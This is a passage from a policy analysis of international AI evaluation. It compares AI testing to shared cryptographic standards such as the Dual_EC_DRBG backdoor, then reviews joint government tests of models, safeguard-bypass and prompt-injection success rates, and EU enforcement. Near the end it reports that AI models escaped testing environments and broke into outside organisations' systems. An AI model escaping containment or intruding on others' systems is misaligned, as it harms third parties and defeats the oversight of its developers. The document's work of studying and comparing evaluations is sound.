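The closer parallel is with safeguards rather than safety tests, because a weaker test in South would not by itself put weak software on North's computers. If Lantern's developer runs one system everywhere and switches off a cyber safeguard for users in South, someone in North may find a way to appear to be in South. The setting could also remain long after South has changed its law, because removing old options is tedious and not urgent.

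### A suspected flaw in a shared standard

A common standard can also spread a weakness, as probably happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, an American random number generator. Encryption depends on secret numbers that nobody can guess. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, published a standard with four ways to generate them, including Dual_EC_DRBG. The International Organization for Standardization had included Dual_EC_DRBG in a standard of its own the year before.

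The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It uses sQ to produce its output and sP to produce its next secret. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can work from the output to sQ and multiply it by d:

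**d × sQ = s × dQ = sP**

This reveals the next secret and therefore all the generator's later output. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can fill them in by trying only about 65,000 possibilities.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. The NSA had supplied P and Q, and NIST hadn't explained where they came from. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated the NSA had written the standard and pushed it through the international process. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it later removed it. Nobody has published d, so the hidden weakness is still only a strong suspicion.

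Voluntary adoption limited the damage. The generator was slow and many cryptographers distrusted it. In 2013, OpenSSL's developers learned that a bug had stopped the generator from working at all in their widely used encryption library, and apparently no user had noticed. But the American company RSA Security had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its own toolkit, so some customers used it without choosing it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

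The network equipment maker Juniper used the generator with a different Q. In 2012 somebody secretly replaced that Q in Juniper's firewall software. The change would have let anyone who knew the matching number decrypt customers' private connections, and Juniper didn't discover it until 2015.

AI evaluation standards will also contain numbers that somebody has to choose, such as a token budget or a pass mark, and whoever chooses them should have to publish the reasons. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem because the standard was public. Outside researchers can't check the NSA's cyber threshold in the same way because it is classified. But publication alone wasn't enough, since NIST didn't advise people to stop using the standard until six years after the Microsoft warning.

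### WAPI

China's WAPI standard for wireless networks, issued in 2003, addressed a real security concern but also protected local companies. Researchers had broken WEP, the encryption in ordinary Wi-Fi, two years earlier, so a replacement made sense. But China planned to make WAPI compulsory for wireless equipment sold there, and it disclosed the encryption algorithm only to a small group of Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with those companies, including possible competitors, and might have had to show them their designs.

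Intel said it would stop selling its wireless chips in China, and three members of the US cabinet wrote to protest. In April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. It then sought international approval for WAPI, but in 2006 members of the International Organization for Standardization rejected it in favor of the rival Wi-Fi security standard. A later attempt also failed. China published the algorithm and, from 2009, approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, so WAPI survived as an extra feature in phones that mostly used ordinary Wi-Fi.

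WAPI is an awkward precedent for AI evaluators, who have good reasons to keep test tasks secret. If South tests foreign models with secret tasks that a local developer has seen, foreign developers will reasonably suspect protectionism. South could publish its method and scoring rules, withhold the tasks from all developers, and let another country's institute inspect them in confidence.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

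On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms or say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

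Systems that share an algorithm also share any weakness in its mathematics, wherever they are and whoever wrote the software, but they can share a remedy too. The companies said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued by Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies, had urged organisations to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible. Without a common standard ready to adopt, each company might have had to choose its own replacement, and many would have lacked the experts to choose well.

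NIST developed these standards through a public contest that began in 2016 and invited cryptographers from any country to submit algorithms and attack each other's. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, one of the later candidates, in about an hour on a single processor core. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to greatly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, without affecting any system in production.

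In 2025, NIST also selected HQC as a backup in case its main method for agreeing on secret keys fails, because the two rely on different mathematics. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the real measure of readiness as the ability to switch algorithms, rather than confidence in any one of them. AI institutes could similarly share one main cyber test and keep a second in reserve.

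### What a voluntary body could do for AI evaluations

A voluntary technical body, including the industry-led kind that some companies favour, could develop good methods for testing frontier models. It could also agree on report formats and maintain free software, as AISI does with Inspect, its open-source program for running evaluations. The history of TCP/IP suggests that free, working tools would spread faster than a long document describing ideal ones.

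But a test's popularity would be a poor guide to its quality. Engineers soon notice when a protocol fails, because their machines can't connect. If a safety test is too weak, Lantern passes and nobody notices the problem. Developers may even prefer the weak test, so it could drive out a better one. The body would need its own version of running code. For example, before approving a method, it could ask two institutes to try the draft separately on a model with a planted ability.

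Thresholds are harder to set. Cryptographers can set a minimum key length because they can calculate roughly what it costs to break a shorter key, and a key that can be broken for $100 is plainly too short. Nobody can yet make that calculation for Lantern's score on a simulated hospital. Even if somebody could, it would still be a political question how much risk to accept in return for a useful model, and most of the people who would bear the risk wouldn't be on the mailing list.

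Internet standards also offer little evidence that a voluntary body could enforce a rule by itself. In *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, Alvestrand (2004) says that the organisation does not try to mandate or police the use of its standards. Short keys finally disappeared from the web after Logjam largely because a few browser makers refused to accept them, so sites that kept using them would have had few visitors. For frontier models, the nearest equivalents to the browser makers are the big cloud companies, several of which develop such models themselves.

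Nottingham suggests a way to combine voluntary standards with law. Legislators set the duty, a technical body separately develops a method for meeting it, and regulators accept that method as evidence of compliance once it has been widely reviewed and used. If the method proves bad, the duty remains and somebody can write a better one. Legislators would still have to extend the duty to internal deployment, which customer pressure doesn't affect.

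## Joint tests: what governments found when they examined the same models

A voluntary body could write a common test method, but governments would still need to know whether two institutes using it are measuring the same danger. The closest they have come is having several institutes test the same model and comparing the results.

Most of these comparisons come from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten governments' testing bodies, none of them Chinese, founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. By then, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, it had refocused on the science of evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three joint exercises that the network had published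 by October 2026, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Singapore and South Korea later tested agents together.

The models in these exercises and their scores are long out of date. The results on how much a score can change for the same model are more durable.

### Three institutes, one model

The simplest comparison was the November 2024 pilot, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on two public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

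| Institute | Maths problems correct | Reading score | Method for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

For the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet Singapore at first recorded nearly three times as many wrong answers. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that the gap came from how their programs picked out the model's final answer and how many tokens they allowed for its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American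 one.

On the reading test, the American team scored 9.4 points higher than the British team because it had spent more time improving its instructions, not because anyone had made a mistake. If a law had set a capability threshold at 80, the model would have crossed it in the United States and stayed below it in Britain and Singapore. For a dangerous capability, the American figure would be the one to act on, since an attacker can also spend time improving instructions.

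The maths result supports having more than one evaluator. Singapore's error was found because two other institutes had tested the same model. A single global institute could have compared its score only with the developer's, which is less useful when the developer has a reason to prefer a low score. But the three institutes could explain the gap between their scores only because they had recorded their settings and were willing to share their code.

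The pilot also comes closest to testing unconnected evaluators, because the institutes made some of their choices separately. It is still a poor substitute for such a test, because their experts met every week and the network itself thought the benchmarks, which measured school maths and reading, were probably too easy for the model. Only total scores were published, so readers can't tell how often the institutes went wrong on the same questions and can't estimate the correlation between their errors.

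### Ten languages and one judge

The second exercise examined whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts were requests for help with crimes, copyright violations or invasions of privacy, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language at the members' institutes then checked its judgments.

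Human raters found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The judge disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages.

Even a low rate of disagreement can hide a serious problem. Japan's institute published detailed counts for 400 Japanese answers from each model:

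| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people rejected | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers that the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Disagreement across all 400 answers | 10% | 4.75% |
| Share of unacceptable answers that the judge missed | 49% | 63% |

The judge missed almost two-thirds of Model 2's bad answers. It seemed more reliable on this model only because there were fewer bad answers. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. Across the languages, its most common error was accepting answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

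All ten languages depended on this one judge, so governments that relied on it without human checks would all have made the same mistakes. Japan's team pointed out that the human annotators could see the judge's decisions while they worked. This may have influenced them, so their true disagreement with the judge could be higher.

Translation also changed what the test measured. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds harmless. Canada's institute noticed that a request for the text of a T.S. Eliot poem no longer tested for copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired. The judge accepted an English story about a man called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name.

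Human annotators also disagreed. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright controls, and only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers, which leaves less than 20% for differences between evaluators.

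Japan and Australia also ran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin themselves, to see whether a slightly different computing setup affected the results. In Japan's run, attempts to trick one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. In the joint findings, about 50% of answers to such attempts were acceptable in the weakest languages, including Japanese, for at least one model, which implies a lower success rate for the attacks than Japan found. But different graders may have produced the two figures, so they don't show whether Japan and Singapore would have graded the same answers differently.

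Britain led a separate set of cyber tests and ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks, one of them from France. The members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved time afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). But because Britain ran both evaluations, the network couldn't compare its scores with a second institute's, the kind of comparison that had exposed Singapore's error.

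### Agents that use tools

The third exercise, which tested agents, was meant to improve testing methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyber capability.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent passed 46% of them on average and the other 23%. These figures are hard to interpret because an agent could fail either by helping with fraud or by being unable to complete a harmless task. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks failed for lack of ability. A more capable agent could therefore score as safer without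 refusing to help with fraud any more often.

Two AI judges assessed the agents this time. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. Both ranges are higher than in February, probably in part because an agent's actions are harder to judge than a single answer. The organisers had also moved the judges' decisions off the annotators' main sheet, which may have made the annotators freer to disagree.

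France's institute improved on one part of the common method by departing from it. The standard instructions asked the judge to decide whether each task was malicious, and the judges sometimes got this wrong. For example, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The institute pointed out that the evaluators already knew which tasks were malicious, and it wrote and tested instructions that didn't ask the judge to decide.

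For the cyber tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on two public sets of hacking puzzles. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

| What differed | Effect on results |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Model E solved about 68% of the easier set, Intercode, and 11% of the harder one, Cybench; Model F solved 57% and 8% |
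| Attempt | On Intercode's 79 tasks, Model E had mixed results on 39 and Model F on 45, succeeding in some attempts and failing in others |
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Wording of instructions | No significant effect |
| Removal of one tool | No significant effect overall, because the models found workarounds |
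| Token budget | Doubling it to 5 million made almost no difference |

The second row shows how easily two institutes could disagree by chance. If a model solves a task half the time, two institutes that each make one attempt will get different results half the time, even with identical equipment. Repeating the test reduces this problem. In this exercise, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

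The institutes also found faults in the tests. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. One task's instructions were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The evaluators found this error by reading the transcripts. Any institute that used the same copy of the task would have underestimated the models in the same way, which makes this a small example of a correlated miss in a real government test.

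The finding on token budgets went out of date fastest. In July 2025, a committee could reasonably have set a global standard of 2.5 million tokens, because a larger budget helped so little. A year later, UK AISI found that the best models could complete far longer tasks with 50 million. It had warned in 2025 that too low a limit might hide what more capable models could do, and had advised evaluators to set the limit past the point where extra tokens stop helping. A standard that required this procedure would have stayed current longer than one that fixed the limit at 2.5 million.

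### Who ran the models

The network had ten members, but far fewer ran the tests. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record each institute's role. The leading institutes usually ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. Australia ran some tests of its own in both 2025 exercises, while France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so only in the third exercise, which the United States didn't join.

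Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent tests, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. The reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work, and an institute may have preferred to specialise. Canada's experience suggests that a lack of money isn't the only explanation.

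This division of labour is sensible if the aim is to improve a shared test. Kenyan staff know which scams are common in Kenya, and Singapore already had the software. But it leaves the network with fewer independent checks than members. A fault in a lead institute's platform would affect the results that every other member analyses. The AI judges were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institute with the Kiswahili speakers had little control over how the judges worked.

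The three exercises provide little evidence about whether a network catches more dangers than separate institutes would. No group of unconnected institutes tested the same models for comparison. Nobody had planted a hidden ability in a model, so there was no known danger to find or miss. No government used the results to decide on a release, and the summary of the February exercise states that its results should not be treated as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

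### What the members have agreed since

In July 2026 the members completed their first best-practice document, which addresses several problems the joint tests revealed. NAAIMES advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way but to adapt the instructions to each model when testing the most it can do. This advice would have favoured the American approach to the reading test. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to run each task several times, report their uncertainty, and check AI judges against human judges on a representative sample.

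Another rule is meant to stop evaluators from tuning their methods on the same questions they use for their reported scores. As a rough guide, they should use a handful of questions to explore, 70–80% to improve their instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. They should also keep full logs and record the model's version, its settings, the company hosting it and whether its safeguards were on. With these records, Singapore and the United States could have traced their disagreement much faster.

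NAAIMES recommends checking early results against the developer's own scores or other published ones and investigating large differences. This is a good way to discover that a host is running a degraded copy of a model, but it could also make evaluators' errors more alike. If Lantern's developer had tested it with too few tokens, an institute that made the same mistake would get a similar score and see no reason to look further. Institutes could reduce this risk by also investigating some results that agree.

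The document leaves out much of what a government would need to know before deciding on a release. Besides agents and the interpretation of results, it excludes attacks on safeguards, assessments that need specialist knowledge, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people. An institute that followed it fully could still lack an agreed way to test whether Lantern would help a novice make a pathogen.

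The members also haven't settled whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice, or which steps an institute with little money should put first. At their 2025 meeting in San Diego, participants couldn't agree on how flexible a report template should be, which is an obstacle to the standard summary that Christoph proposes. They also left open whether every test should start from a specific account of how harm could occur.

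UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members have since published their own answers to some of these questions. France's institute suggests starting with the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible, except about material such as dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. Singapore's discusses how to test a whole AI system rather than the model alone. The network plans to work on agents next.

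### Two governments test a model before release

Britain and the United States went further than the network in 2024, when their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed models, before release. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the Anthropic test among the first real signs of collaboration between the institutes.

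The institutes shared their findings, but each ran its own tests. Both could routinely get around the safeguards on the version of Claude they received. Their agreement is better evidence than one institute's result because their attacks weren't exactly the same. It is still weak evidence about rarer dangers, since other models' safeguards were also easy to defeat at the time.

Cyber scores are harder to compare because the two institutes used different challenges. If one institute reports a higher success rate, its challenges may be easier. Adding a few shared challenges would help the institutes tell whether a gap comes from the tasks or from how each institute runs the model.

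The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the upgraded Claude in October 2024, but neither institute had the power to delay the release. They published their joint report the following month.

### Testing another country's models

An institute can download a foreign open-weight model, unlike a closed one, and test it without the developer's permission. CAISI did this with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running them on its own servers and comparing them with American models on 19 benchmarks. It published the results in September 2025.

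The largest differences concerned security. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely to follow harmful instructions that an attacker had hidden in their work. These findings are useful to anyone considering DeepSeek, including people in China.

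But CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes American industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American leadership and warned against relying on foreign AI. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, so the evaluation combined security with politics. This doesn't make the security results wrong, but it gives other governments a reason to want a second opinion. They can download the same weights and run their own tests.

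Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3 with CAISI. Its second opinion makes the result more credible, especially because Britain has less commercial interest in it. But both institutes used The Last Ones, so their agreement can't show whether results on that simulated network would hold on real ones.

China can't examine American models as thoroughly. Most of the strongest are closed, so a Chinese institute would have to use the public versions, whose safeguards block many dangerous requests. It would learn whether ordinary users could easily misuse a model, but much less about what someone who stole the weights could do. An exchange of test results between the two countries would therefore be very unequal unless American developers gave Chinese evaluators deeper access, which seems unlikely.

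All these tests also come too late to stop a release, because the developer has already published the weights.

### What only one institute could find

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's Zero Energy network without human help in every completed run, and carried out original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never beaten it. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

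The network had no defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results are therefore better evidence about an attacker who already has that access than about one who starts with less. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fully fair only if that model had the same extra access.

A second institute could help settle this by repeating the test with the correct access. Computing for ten runs would cost roughly $1,700, based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run. The main expenses would be building the network, hiring people who can check what the model did, and getting a version of the model without its safeguards.

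A region without such a facility would probably not have made the discovery itself. The public puzzles that NAAIMES members used in 2025 are much simpler than a hardened company network, so even a very high score on them would have been little evidence that Astra could take over such a network. Testing also requires access to the model, and even the EU, which has a law behind it, has had to wait for access to some models.

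Such a region could still read AISI's report and act on it. Publication gave every government the main finding for free, which is a strong argument for relying on a well-equipped institute. But other regions then depend on AISI's choices about what to test and publish, and on OpenAI's willingness to provide the model. They also have to trust AISI's account of the setup error, because they can't check for other errors themselves.

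Lending Zero Energy to other institutes would let them check the result, but any flaw in its design would also affect their tests, just as the institutes in 2025 shared a puzzle with the wrong file name. NAAIMES could ask one member to repeat AISI's test with the access corrected, which would show how much the setup error mattered. Another member could build a different network and test the same models on it, to see whether they can defeat well-protected networks in general or had found something peculiar to Zero Energy.

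## What developers have done where the rules differ

Unless a law requires otherwise, developers decide which institutes may test their closed models. They also choose where to work, which voluntary codes to sign, when to launch in each region and how long to keep a model in-house. Any of these choices could be regulatory arbitrage, but there is little firm evidence that developers have made them to avoid safety evaluations.

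Strong evidence would show that a developer faced weaker evaluation rules because of its choice, and that it would have chosen differently if the rules had been the same everywhere. The grades in the table reflect how well the record meets these two criteria.

| Form | What developers have done | Evidence of arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | No known case; OpenAI briefly threatened to leave the EU in 2023 | None |
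| Refusal to sign | Meta rejected the EU Code; xAI signed only its safety chapter | Moderate for Meta, none for xAI |
| Late or withheld European releases | Several, mostly because of privacy or competition law | Weak |
| Unequal access for evaluators | The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 about three months after selected partners | Weak |
| Internal deployment | Developers use and test models for months before release, partly outside EU rules | The gap is real, but the motive is unproven |

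### Relocation

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters, staff or training to escape evaluation rules. A company could still put its next data centre or research team somewhere with laxer rules without saying why, and cheap electricity would seem enough to explain the choice.

The best-known threat to leave came in May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. California passed the milder SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

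Moving would do little to help a developer avoid the EU's rules anyway. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that a US address doesn't put a developer beyond the EU regulator's reach. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

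The fact that nobody has moved is therefore weak evidence that developers find the EU's rules tolerable. Rules on internal use, such as California's, would be a better test because a developer might escape them by moving. But California's rules have applied for less than a year and mostly require documentation.

### Who signed the EU Code

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, had 26 companies, none of them a leading Chinese developer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among those that signed. Microsoft, IBM and Cohere also signed. Google did so despite warning that the Code and the Act could slow the development of AI in Europe.

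xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far. Since the chapter it accepted is the one that deals with dangerous-capability evaluations, its partial signature is evidence against evaluation avoidance.

Meta did not sign any part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta stayed in the European market, where the Act still requires it to evaluate any model with systemic risk. But it avoided committing to the Code's more specific demands, including outside evaluators and tests for four named risks. The safety framework Meta had published that February covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons,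 so signing would probably have required more testing.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is the closest documented case of a developer choosing weaker evaluation rules, but it isn't a clear one, because Kaplan objected to the Code in general and a company could have refused to sign over copyright alone. Refusing may not have saved Meta much work either, since the Commission had warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information. Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed or to comply with all three chapters in another way. Nobody outside Meta and the Commission can yet tell whether Meta's alternative involves weaker tests.

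### Late releases in Europe

Several AI products reached Europe months after their first launch, usually because of privacy and competition law. People often blame these delays on "EU regulation" without saying which regulation they mean.

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Main known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy: the Irish regulator wanted more information about data protection |
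| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy: a dispute over training on Europeans' public posts |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation; privacy law on training data was the main dispute |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition law: Apple objected to rules on working with rivals' products |
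| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |

Details of these launches make safety testing an unlikely cause. Apple isn't a frontier developer, but its case is the clearest. It offered Apple Intelligence in the EU on Macs months before iPhones, and the competition rules it objected to covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. A safety problem with the model would have affected both. Meta withheld Llama models that could interpret images but let Europeans download its text models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Sora was also late in Britain, which had no compulsory tests.

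The dates support the same conclusion. Every launch in the table came before August 2025, when, according to Lawfare, the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Companies prepare for laws in advance, so the Act could still have affected these launches, but none of the five was waiting for a compulsory evaluation to finish.

Two developers also didn't use the start date to delay compliance. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, in Europe as well as elsewhere. If the grace period had mattered much to them, they could have tried to launch a week earlier. However, the benefit was uncertain because both companies had signed the Code and regulators might have treated later versions as new models.

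There is no well-documented case of a developer withholding a frontier model from Europe because the model would fail a dangerous-capability test or because the developer didn't want to run one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is a possible case. It launched in July 2025 as the first product OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology, and it wasn't immediately available in the EU. But OpenAI gave no reason for the delay, and an agent that logs in to people's accounts also raises privacy questions.

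### Who could test Mythos

In 2026, European officials had more trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos models than European consumers had ever had with chatbots. Anthropic restricted the models everywhere because of their hacking abilities, so nobody could test them just by buying a subscription.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Britain's AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview; the EU was starting to negotiate for access |
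| June | Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved partners and agreed to share it with the EU |
| 12 June | A US export order barred non-US citizens from using Mythos |
| Late June | The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations |
| 10 September | The Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 |

The length of the delay in EU access depends on the starting point. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiations. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts three months, starting from the release to selected partners. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) also counts three months, but starts from Anthropic's promise of access. It adds that ENISA still had no access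 to the newer Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic did not fully control who had access to Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 June that the export order had shut down other versions of Mythos and cut off ENISA, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version. A week later, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026) reported the first relaxation of the order, which helped only US organisations. However willing Anthropic was, a European agency could hardly have started testing in those weeks.

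The export order doesn't obviously explain what happened in July and August, and the public explanations give little detail. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI, both American developers facing the same EU law, therefore gave access at different times, which suggests that the law wasn't the only cause. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the export order named Anthropic's models.

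The delay would count as arbitrage only if it had let Anthropic benefit from weaker rules, and it doesn't appear to have done so. Before 2 August the AI Office could only ask for access informally, and by then Anthropic had agreed to ENISA's request. The release to partners went ahead without a European test, but no EU rule required one. Anthropic also gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, so the EU wasn't the only authority left out.

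A developer might give one institute access before another for ordinary reasons. AISI had already tested several Anthropic models and had staff and secure computers ready. A careful developer would also want to check a new agency's security before giving it access. Anthropic may also have preferred evaluators that couldn't fine it. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

According to Nieuws.nl, ENISA was testing how well Mythos finds vulnerabilities, which an agency might do mainly to defend European networks. Access for that purpose differs from an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act, which could lead to restrictions on a model.

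Whatever the cause, the delay reduced the benefit of having several evaluators. If AISI had missed a danger in Mythos 5 in June, ENISA could not have caught it until September.

### Internal deployment

Developers keep models in-house for months, but they did so before there were any release rules to avoid. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. At launch, it said its staff had already been using the model for work such as programming and customer support.

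Part of that time went on safety testing, which is a good reason to wait. Showing arbitrage would require evidence that developers now keep models internal for longer because of the rules on release, and no developer has published figures that would settle this. Even if its developer had no such motive, Lantern could be dangerous inside the developer's network while the law treated it as a research project.

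In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had signed the EU Code.

### The first EU enforcement test

The incidents came just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. At the end of July, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor developers around the world. It then went through several steps:

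1. On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports that those with systemic-risk models got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the topics.
2. On 11 September, Regnier told developers to get their models under control and mentioned the Commission's power to recall them (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).
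3. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).
4. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January.

A spokesperson for the European Commission said it had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission hasn't found that either company broke the law.

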